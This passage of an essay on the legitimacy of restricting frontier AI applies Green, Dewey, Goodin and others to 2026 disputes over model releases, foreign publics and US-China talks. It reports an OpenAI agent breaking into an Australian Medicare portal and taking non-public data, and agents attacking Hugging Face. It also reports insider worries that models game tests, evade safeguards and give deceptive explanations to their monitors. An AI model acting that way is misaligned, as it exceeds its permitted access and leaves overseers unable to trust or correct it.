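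Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every general release until they had a standard, but the public had both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 by 9 July, before the framework was finished. The speed of those decisions counts in favour of informal negotiation. So does the pace of the technology, because a detailed rule could be out of date within months, as Ball acknowledged. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

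An informal process may produce good decisions for a while, but developers can't plan releases around it, and voters can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the hearing that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies, an objection that holds even if every letter was wise.

### Legislatures and regulators

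A statute about frontier AI removes most of the doubt about whether officials are authorised to act. The statutes now in force or about to take effect give officials very different powers.

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish safety frameworks. In California, the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish one, hides an incident or breaks the promises in its framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't let an official stop a release because the model looks dangerous. The state can penalise a developer for releasing a model that its framework commits it to holding back, but the developer decides which commitments to include.

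The EU's AI Act goes much further, allowing the European Commission to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and test the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must give the provider a chance to respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

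Voters do not elect the Commission, but the European Parliament and ministers from the member states passed the Act that gives it these powers. On technical subjects, legislators usually decide which interest to protect and how much power to give, and specialists decide individual cases. Democratic authorisation becomes weaker as the statute becomes vaguer, because the specialists then also decide what the public interest is.

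In the United States, CAISI has the expertise to judge models but has so far had no power to restrict them. The export bureau has that power, if its reading of the law is correct, but evaluating models is not its main job. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI carry out the safety reviews and that the bureau act only on a written finding from CAISI. This would meet Raz's standard better than the present arrangement does. But Congress would have to pay for a larger CAISI and make sure that companies don't stop sharing information for fear of how the bureau will use it.

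A purely voluntary scheme may miss the company that most needs review, because the least careful developer has the most reason to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the June framework will have gaps if major developers don't take part.

### What a developer may decide for itself

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and withheld it from the public. The company needed no special authority to do this, because an owner may ordinarily decline to sell a product and nobody else had a right to Mythos. Anthropic also did not prevent anyone from building or using another model.

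But choosing the partners was more than an ordinary business decision, because it determined which defenders got a head start on attackers. A software company on Anthropic's list got that head start in April, while a small hospital that wasn't on the list had to hope its suppliers were on it. Anthropic knew what the model could do, but it had no particular claim to know which hospitals or power stations the public most needed to protect.

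Under the June order, the developer and the government choose the partners together. This lets officials responsible for critical infrastructure contribute their knowledge and gives the choice some democratic authority. It also lets the developer and the government favour their friends. Ball warned that if only a few organisations have access to frontier AI, they will probably be ones that already have economic and political power, including the government.

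A developer has authority over its own products but not over its competitors'. Anthropic has the right to hold back its own model, but when it asks for a law that would make other developers do the same, it speaks as a citizen or a lobbyist, and the legislature decides.

### A company against an elected government

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully automated killing, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The US government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic's legal challenge to the designation was still pending in July. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department kept its agreement to test Anthropic's models.

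The case against Anthropic's refusal is a serious one:

1. Citizens disagree about how much surveillance and automation national defence requires.
2. They elect a government to decide such questions, and can vote it out if they dislike the result.
3. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives.
4. So a company that imposes its own answer on the armed forces takes a decision that belongs to the voters.

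The last step doesn't follow if the government can get what it wants another way. A pacifist printer who won't print army recruitment posters leaves the army free to find another printer. Anthropic's refusal likewise left the Pentagon free to buy from a competitor, build its own model or ask Congress for a law compelling the company to supply it.

The argument is stronger when the government has fewer alternatives. If one company had the only model that could defend the country's power grid, its refusal to help would amount to a veto over policy, and the government would have a good case for a law requiring it to do so. Anthropic wasn't in that position, since other American companies were also developing frontier models.

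The government has the same freedom to stop buying from Anthropic. A supply-chain designation goes further because it can discourage other companies from dealing with the supplier. To justify one, the government needs evidence that the supplier endangers its systems, and a disagreement about contract terms isn't evidence of that. If the government made the designation to punish the refusal, it used a security power to win a commercial and political dispute.

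Anthropic's expertise supports only part of its position. The company is well placed to judge whether a model is reliable enough to select targets without a human. It has no special expertise in deciding how much privacy citizens should give up for security, though it can point out that the law already protects their privacy. It can still refuse to take part and explain why, as any citizen may.

A company that defies a binding order claims to know the public interest better than the institutions with authority to decide. Under Green's test, it would also have to show that lawful opposition would not serve the public as well. A developer with lawyers, money and access to legislators will rarely be able to show that. If an order is plainly unlawful, the company can ask a court to suspend it, which leaves the decision to a judge.

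### Employees

Employees can know about a danger before the public or the government does, but they have no authority over the developer or its competitors. They don't need authority to publish an open letter, such as the July 2026 employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, because a letter is not binding. Readers can weigh the signatories' knowledge against their interests. Some employees own shares in their companies, so calling for a slowdown may go against their financial interest, unless they expect a slowdown to protect their employer's lead.

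Employees can also refuse to work on a project. If enough refuse at once, they may stop it, but like strikers, they have only withdrawn their own labour. An employee who secretly alters a model or deletes its weights goes further, because she decides for everyone else at the company and for its customers. She could claim that an emergency justified this if the danger were immediate and nobody would listen. That claim is weaker if a regulator must read her report, because she then has an alternative to acting alone. California's law supports that alternative by protecting employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

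### Claims that others can check

Officials, companies and employees can all claim to act for the public, and some of them will be wrong. The procedure used to impose a restriction can let other people find out whether the claim behind it is wrong.

Published criteria expose favouritism and also let a developer predict what will happen to its model. In the Fable 5 case, a useful criterion would have specified how serious a method of bypassing safeguards must be before the government may withdraw a model. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score each method on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon method would score low on added capability. A government could publish a similar scale, but it should not simply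 adopt one that developers have written for themselves.

A written finding commits officials to reasons that others can test. If the Commerce Department had stated that Fable 5 could do something no other public model could, independent researchers could have tried to reproduce the result. When publishing the method would help attackers, officials can publish a summary and give the full finding to a court and the relevant committees of Congress. The Atlantic Council proposes that the committees receive the finding within 48 hours and that it show broad, ongoing harm. Requiring ongoing harm may be too strict, since officials couldn't act until the harm had begun.

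An appeal lets someone who didn't make the finding review it. Anthropic could negotiate with the officials who had issued the order, but its flagship model was offline while they talked, so it had strong reasons to accept their terms whether or not the officials were right. A judge who could suspend the order within a few days would have reduced that pressure. The judge would also have had to decide whether the 2018 Act covered remote access.

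An expiry date makes officials justify the restriction again when they know more. It matters most for emergency orders, whose justification weakens over time. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, an order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 order, which lasted 18 days. A seven-day limit would have forced the government to produce its evidence by 19 June, while customers were still waiting for the model to return.

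## People outside the jurisdiction: external publics

Published findings, appeals and expiry dates mainly protect people who can vote or go to court in the country that imposes a restriction. Many people who depend on an American model, or could be harmed by one, live elsewhere. They form external publics, meaning people who are affected by a decision or able to judge it but don't belong to the political community that makes it.

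Green's test seems to leave out people outside the jurisdiction, because a claimant has to appeal to an interest that his fellow citizens recognise as public. But in section 146, Green considered whether this recognition could come from other people.

### Recognition from the slaves

Section 146 returns to the citizen who wants to help a slave when neither the law nor his neighbours see any good in it. Green set out an argument on the citizen's behalf:

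1. The state has authority because it upholds the claims people have on one another and reconciles them.
2. Its commands are therefore supreme only if they take all those claims into account.
3. A law against helping slaves ignores the slaves' claims, so it lacks that authority.
4. The other citizens can't see this, because the private interests that slavery breeds have mastered their conscience.
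5. Citizens in this condition are not the "sole organs of the recognition" that turns a power into a right. The slaves can supply it, and so can anyone else who knows of the action and in whom the idea of a common good "operates freely".

Green introduced the argument with "it may be argued" and then conceded that people could truthfully make it. He denied only that it settles whether the citizen may break the law, because the duty to obey may still outweigh the duty to help.

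The argument fixes a weakness in the recognised-interest test. If only citizens could recognise an interest as public, any claim could fail because their society profited so much from a wrong that none of them noticed it.

But Green did not explain how to tell that private interest has mastered a society's conscience. A campaigner who loses an argument at home can always say that greed has blinded his neighbours and quote sympathetic foreigners instead. He needs separate evidence, for instance that the people who reject his claim profit from the practice, while those who don't profit tend to accept the claim. Green also left open how many outsiders must agree, and what to do when they have interests of their own. For example, a foreign government that calls an American model dangerous may hope that its own companies will catch up.

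Applying the argument to foreigners takes a further step, because a slave lives and works under the laws of the state that excludes him, while a programmer in Toronto does not live under American law. Green's later sections help with this step. In section 151 he says that anyone capable of living in a society has, at least potentially, a right to free life "as between him and all men". Section 152 describes how recognition of this right spread in practice from members of one family or tribe to families that paid each other compensation for a killing, and later to fellow citizens. In section 154 Green concludes that a right belonging to every human being must be a claim on "human society as a whole". He complains that his contemporaries had hardly absorbed this idea and tended to think it had no place in dealings between countries.

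### Affected or coerced

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey defined a public as the people whom others' dealings affect indirectly, but seriously enough that the effects need systematic management. This definition applies across borders. The people affected become an organised public only when officials look after their interests. Dewey feared that industry had spread such effects so widely that people could feel them without being able to trace their source.

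But the definition doesn't establish what these people are entitled to. Under the all-affected principle, they are entitled to a say in the decision.

Robert Goodin defended that principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He asked how a democracy can decide who belongs to the demos, the group of people entitled to vote. A vote can't settle this, because someone would first have to decide who may take part. Countries usually decide by territory or nationality. Goodin thought these were only rough stand-ins for what matters, which is that people who live together usually affect one another's interests.

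Goodin then found a difficulty in the principle itself. Suppose a country is deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights. Few people abroad would notice a refusal, but publication might expose hospitals in a hundred countries to new attacks. Nobody can list the people affected until the country has decided, and the decision may depend on who was on the list. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision on any question might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world.

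Arash Abizadeh used a narrower principle in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argued that a state has to justify its use and threats of force to everyone subject to them, and that in a democracy this means giving them a part in the decision. Border guards threaten foreigners as well as citizens, so citizens have no right to settle border policy alone. On this principle, the hospitals abroad would have no claim to a vote, because a state that lets a developer publish weights may endanger them but doesn't give them orders or threaten them with force.

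### Does everyone get a vote on everything?

Goodin's conclusion strikes many people as absurd. Robert Nozick had already given a counterexample to the idea behind it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her choice greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it, because some decisions belong to a person however much they matter to others.

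David Miller's objection in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) is that people who vote together have to trust one another enough to listen, make sacrifices and accept defeat. This is easier in a group whose members have some sympathy for one another, share some principles, and stay together long enough for the losers of one vote to win another. A demos assembled from whoever has a stake in one model's release would have none of these advantages. The same minority might lose every vote, or the group might never vote together again.

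Defenders of the principle have some replies. Goodin accepted that a worldwide vote was not feasible and looked for substitutes, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should match their stake in it. This removes much of the absurdity, since a person with almost nothing at stake would have almost no say.

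Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes creates another problem. If 300 citizens each have a stake of 1 and 20 foreigners each have a stake of 30, the foreigners outvote the citizens 600 to 300. The foreigners may deserve to win, but everyone has a reason to exaggerate their stake, and someone has to measure the stakes.

A defender can also reply to Miller that solidarity sometimes follows from shared institutions. Citizens of EU countries elect a common parliament, although many of them feel little attachment to one another. Miller could respond that these countries were already unusually alike. But even if he is right, his objection applies only to making decisions together. A company can warn strangers of a danger, explain itself to them and pay for damage it causes without any solidarity between them.

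### Witness, claimant, co-decider, enforcer

The arguments become easier to assess once one separates four roles that an external public might play.

A witness helps to show that an interest is public and that a threat to it is real. Section 146 supports this role. A witness must know the case and be free from the private interest that may be distorting judgement at home, but doesn't have to be affected. An engineer in Zurich who uses no American models may be a better witness to their dangers than a Californian who owns shares in a company that develops them. Her testimony isn't binding, but a legislature that dismisses it should be able to explain why.

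A claimant is someone to whom the decision-maker owes reasons, and sometimes also a warning or compensation. Being seriously affected by a decision is enough to make someone a claimant. Someone who knowingly exposes other people to grave danger and thinks he owes them no explanation is treating their safety as if it counted for nothing, and a border doesn't make that acceptable. The Trail Smelter arbitration is an old precedent. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms in Washington State, whose owners had no vote in Canada. In 1938 the tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000, and in 1941 it set rules for the smelter's future emissions.

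A co-decider shares the decision itself, which takes more than being affected, as Nozick's suitors show. The claim is good only if reasons, warnings and compensation could not make up for the harm, and if the outsiders cannot protect themselves through their own law. A model that might help someone start a pandemic would meet both conditions for almost everyone alive. Even then, Miller's objection leaves them without a body in which they could decide together. Their claim is a reason for governments to build one, but it doesn't entitle a Kenyan to vote in American elections. (Goodin's principle would also cover people not yet born, who can't vote in any body.)

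An enforcer acts through its own law, so it needs neither the all-affected principle nor section 146. Australians are an external public of the United States, but their own parliament may regulate what happens in Australia. International law has long allowed states to act on some harm that begins elsewhere. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice held, on its president's casting vote, that the prosecution did not violate international law. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions, but not the general principle that a state may punish harm that takes effect on its territory.

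A country that enforces its rules against a foreign developer can affect people outside its own borders. If an Australian rule changes how a Californian company trains its models, the company's American customers become an external public of Australia, and the Australian government owes them reasons for the rule too.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients'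 records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company told the Australians on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency in charge noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

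Australians had no part in the dealings between OpenAI and its agent, but the consequences reached one of their public services. They fit Dewey's definition of a public well, and their case also illustrates his fear that a public may not know it is one. For almost three months, no official knew that they had grounds for complaint against OpenAI.

They were claimants, and OpenAI's first obligation to them was a prompt warning. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the portal was vulnerable, so another intruder could have used the same flaw in the meantime. But no law required the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A reporting duty in the developer's own country wouldn't necessarily have helped. Under California's law,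 for example, incident reports go to a state office and not to affected people abroad.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and said the company would now notify the people affected immediately and support mandatory reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Sam Altman declined to appear. A parliament has little power over a witness who stays abroad, so the Australians got their explanation from the person OpenAI chose to send.

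The same article describes a survey from August, before the government had disclosed the breach, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The responses show that Australians were already worried for reasons other than the breach, but not which limits they would support. The breach itself is better evidence, because it shows that an agent can cause a foreign government trouble that nobody intended.

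On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator whose standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to keep security controls throughout a model's development and report misaligned behaviour quickly, or face penalties that the government has not yet specified. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the breach violated any existing Australian law.

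The plan is less settled than the announcement suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the government's review had recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The bill is not due until 2027. The government also withheld the review's findings, so Australians can't check whether the proposals fit the problem.

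The bigger limitation is that Australia's leverage comes from its market. OpenAI wants Australian customers, so it will probably comply. A developer with no business in the country could send an agent into the same portal and ignore the regulator, unless its own government helped enforce the penalty.

Australians still have no good claim to help decide how OpenAI trains its models. Duties to contain its agents, give prompt warnings and pay for damage would protect Australians well enough against this kind of harm, and Australian law can impose those duties on a company that does business in Australia.

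### A third party at home

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July during a test of their hacking ability, was an outsider to the test but not part of an external public in the sense used here. As an American company, it could sue in an American court, and its American staff could vote for the legislators who make the rules.

OpenAI owed both Hugging Face and Australia an explanation because its agents had broken into both. Nationality changed what each victim could do if the explanation was late or poor. OpenAI discovered the Australian breach while reviewing its training runs after the Hugging Face attack became known. A rule requiring developers to search their records after any serious incident and notify every victim they find would protect people in every country without giving any of them a vote.

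### Europeans and Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the European Union was pressing Anthropic to let key European companies use its Mythos model to find flaws in their software. Anthropic wanted to agree, but the White House refused to let it, according to Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Anthropic complied, though Zvi doubted that the government had any legal power to refuse. He could only guess whether officials were worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans.

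A company that refuses to sell someone a useful product doesn't normally owe them an explanation. The Europeans had a stronger claim to one than a disappointed customer, because Anthropic was willing to give them access and a government stopped it, and because the danger they wanted protection from came partly from the same American industry. If a factory upstream makes both a pollutant and the only filter that removes it, the people downstream can reasonably ask why they can't have the filter.

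The White House may have had a good answer, because each additional company with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. Europeans could accept that as a public reason, since they would suffer from a theft too. If the details were secret, American officials could have shared them with European governments in confidence.

European companies are less persuasive witnesses because they wanted a valuable tool for themselves. Their best argument, which didn't depend on their own interest, was that American and European banks run much of the same software, so a repair made in Frankfurt may also protect a bank in Ohio.

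The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a dangerous model, but not make an American company supply one. An external public with a large market can keep a model out much more easily than it can get one. It can also buy elsewhere, and Zvi expected informal American controls to give foreign customers more reason not to depend on American models.

### The foreign nationals who lost Fable 5

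The order of 12 June named only foreign nationals, although everyone then lost Fable 5. Those foreigners were not all in the same position.

A customer in Toronto lost a service after the government threatened Anthropic, but nobody threatened her. She was affected by coercion without being subject to it, so Abizadeh's principle gives her no obvious claim to a say, while Goodin's does. In a 2010 reply to Abizadeh, Miller drew a related distinction, arguing that coercion forces a person to do a particular thing, whereas prevention closes one option and leaves others open. The customer could still use other models, including Anthropic's older ones. That weakens any claim to share in the decision, but she was still owed an explanation because she had arranged her work around the model.

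Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States have a better case. They live under American law but can't vote on it. In this one respect they resemble Green's slave, though they have legal rights and are free to leave. The government ordered Anthropic to deny them access to its model because of their nationality. The limits of export law may explain why the order named only foreigners, but they don't explain why a Canadian engineer would pose a greater danger than an American one.

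Some foreign users' losses reached an American court indirectly, as losses to their employer. Legion's lawsuit alleged that its business had suffered because its Canadian teams lost access, according to Mondaq. A self-employed Canadian would have found it harder to bring a similar loss before the court.

Mondaq also reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with such orders. This could leave foreigners worse off next time. In June Americans lost Fable 5 too, which gave them a reason to complain. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality, a future order could shut out only foreigners, and American voters would have less reason to object.

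### What governments have agreed

Before any of these disputes, political theorists had asked who authorises global rules for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal objected that writers on AI governance mostly ask whether it produces good outcomes and neglect the procedures behind it. They argued that global governance needs at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, and that much of what exists for AI falls short. Huw Roberts and colleagues, more concerned with feasibility, argued in *Global AI Governance* (2024) that rivalry between states and poorly functioning international institutions both stand in the way of a powerful new world body. They preferred to strengthen and coordinate existing institutions.

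These recommendations can conflict, because existing institutions leave many people out. A United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives in 2024 and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of them.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence without prescribing policy. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country and is due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is a witness in the sense of section 146, or at least close to one, because its members are supposed to know the subject and to be independent of any government. The dialogue lets countries ask for reasons, but no one is obliged to give them. Neither body can stop a release or order compensation.

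The United States and China have gone further, but only with each other. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026).

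Such a channel could matter a great deal. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, as one broke into the Medicare portal, China might mistake it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu said that much depends on how the text defines an incident and who is at each end of the channel.

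Xi also asked that AI remain under human control, which about eight in ten Americans want their own government to ensure. Agreement between rivals is good evidence that they share an interest, since each has reason to distrust a rule that would help the other. However, the Chinese government doesn't have to win elections, so its position may not reflect what the Chinese public wants.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. The two statements are consistent if he would accept rules made with China but not global ones.

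The arguments for sharing a decision don't justify making China the exception. Australians had suffered a breach, and Europeans had asked for help in defending their banks. The United States negotiates with China because China builds its own advanced models and can refuse to restrain them, so the United States could gain from a bargain. Australia has much less to offer in return. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside China and the United States, and the incident channel, as the two governments have described it, would not carry a warning to any of them.

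## Where the recognised-interest test fails for AI

Green's test suits a case like slavery, where people had seen the facts for years and only had to admit what those facts implied. A frontier model, by contrast, may be obsolete before most people have heard of it. The people who know the model best work for the company that owns it, and anyone can use a chatbot to influence what the public thinks about AI.

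These difficulties matter most to someone who claims a right against the law, since Green let a legislature act on its own judgement of the general well-being. But supporters of new AI laws also cite public recognition as part of their case, so they have the same problem if that recognition is missing or worthless.

### Recognition that comes too late

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model in March that can take over waterworks' control systems. The first attack comes in June, polls show public alarm in September, and the legislature passes a ban the following spring. By then thousands of people have copies that nobody can recall. An engineer who wanted to stop the release in March could not have pointed to any public concern about models that attack waterworks.

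She could have pointed to the more general interest in safe drinking water, which people have long recognised. Green's fast driver could not complain that the public had never considered his particular carriage. Similarly, a statute can name a harm in advance, as California's does with mass casualties, and leave officials to decide whether a new model could cause it.

Defining in advance which models are dangerous is much harder, since detailed rules soon go out of date. Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional that developers might one day change a model's weights every week, or continuously, and give each user a different version. Reviewers would then have no finished model to examine. Ball would therefore regulate the company, including how it makes decisions and uses its own models. The public would have to keep track of a handful of companies instead of every model they make.

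General wording gives officials more discretion, which some will use against harmless models. It also can't cover a harm that nobody thought to name.

### Facts that stay inside the company

On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said AI's power was dangerously outpacing human control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two main worries. One is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the tests and get around safeguards. The other is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning and give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training.

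The insiders were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders also find an internal model harder to judge, because customers don't use it and so can't notice when it misbehaves, and readers of an article based on unnamed sources can't check what those sources saw.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public scrutiny often makes companies improve a released product, but that internal use has no similar check. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a model. In other high-risk industries, regulators begin their scrutiny earlier, when people understand the risks least.

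People can recognise an interest in human control of AI without knowing about any particular model, but they need to know about a developer's models to tell whether it is threatening that interest. A developer could therefore truthfully say that the public sees no danger in its internal models, when the public sees none only because the developer has kept the facts secret.

Disclosure is the obvious remedy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Governments that classify their tests, as the United States does, have a similar problem. When a full explanation is impossible, Abiri recommends stable published principles and short, plain-language reasons. He is mainly concerned with the power that AI systems themselves have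 over people, but his remedies would also suit a government.

Disclosure can help thieves and competitors, so a company would have to give some of the information to a regulator in confidence. The company also writes its own report. If the insiders are right that models give their monitors deceptive explanations, even an honest company could report that a model is safe when it isn't.

### GPT-2 and the early alarm

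People can also raise the alarm too soon. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. The company published a small version but withheld the full one for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that these intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits.

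Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to verify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Policy specialists mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing dangerous research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Several researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers.

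In November OpenAI reported that readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it. It also admitted that determined people could build such a model themselves.

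The lack of misuse by November could mean either that the delay worked or that it was pointless, so what happened after the full release is better evidence. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, looked back on the decision, which he had helped explain to the public as OpenAI's policy director. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did occur, but mostly with much better models that came far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. The most disruptive use was probably churning out poor writing for money, which OpenAI had not predicted. Clark also suspected that the slow release had provoked some people into building copies.

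When OpenAI restricted GPT-2, it was right that people have an interest in not being deceived and about how models could threaten that interest, but wrong about how soon and how badly. A whole public could make the same mistake, although GPT-2 is not a clear case of this. Experts disagreed, most people had no opinion, and OpenAI restricted only its own model, which it could do without anyone else recognising the interest.

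Officials can make the opposite mistake. Ball recalled in Hyperdimensional that a draft executive order, leaked about seven months before the Fable 5 dispute, had dismissed AI's catastrophic risks as a "purely speculative suspicion".

Clark concluded that strong claims need strong evidence. OpenAI had tested how synthetic news articles compared with real ones, but it had no experiment to support its warning that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic had much better evidence when it withheld Mythos seven years later, because the model had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. Software companies can check whether such flaws are real, but nobody can fully test whether a model would help someone start a pandemic. A rule that required an experiment for every danger would therefore leave out some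 of the worst ones.

### Opinion that a chatbot can shift

The test loses much of its value if someone can manufacture public recognition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can change people's opinions. The researchers, several from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, gathered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments.

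In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. The researchers offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the proposals and research them in advance. They later gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching, which included the chance to practise against the AI that had beaten them. A third experiment used professional canvassers. The table shows how far people moved towards the proposal, compared with the control group.

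| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by providing more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

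In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. They also detected no lasting effect on donations.

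Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer could, for instance, let its chatbot argue against a bill that would regulate the developer. The study doesn't show that any company has done this. Its participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and getting voters to do the same would be much harder.

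Recognition can still have value when it results from persuasion. Green's citizen was also trying to persuade people when he called the slave "a man and a brother", but his listeners could compare his words with what they saw every day. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims in each 14-minute conversation, and few people can check that many in that time.

An opinion could therefore reasonably count as recognition only if people still hold it after some months and after hearing the other side. Most of the shift in this study would fail that standard. But applying the standard takes months, and the engineer who wants to stop the waterworks model can't wait that long. People who talk to the same chatbot every day might also keep an opinion for as long as the chatbot keeps repeating it.

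### When both interests are public

The test can also fail to produce an answer even when it works as Green intended. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, it was protecting the public's interest in keeping a dangerous tool from criminals. The public also has an interest in letting many defenders use that tool. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, imagined an excluded user asking why someone who means no harm can't have access. Green's third condition doesn't decide between these two interests, because neither is merely that of a class.

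Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in a given month. With 50 organisations the chance of a leak that month is about 5%, and with 500 it is about 39%. Suppose also that 50 organisations could repair 60% of the country's critical software, and 500 could repair 90%. People can recognise the interests in both preventing leaks and repairing software, and still disagree about whether 50 or 500 organisations should have access, because the choice depends on how harmful a leak would be and how soon other models will find the same flaws.

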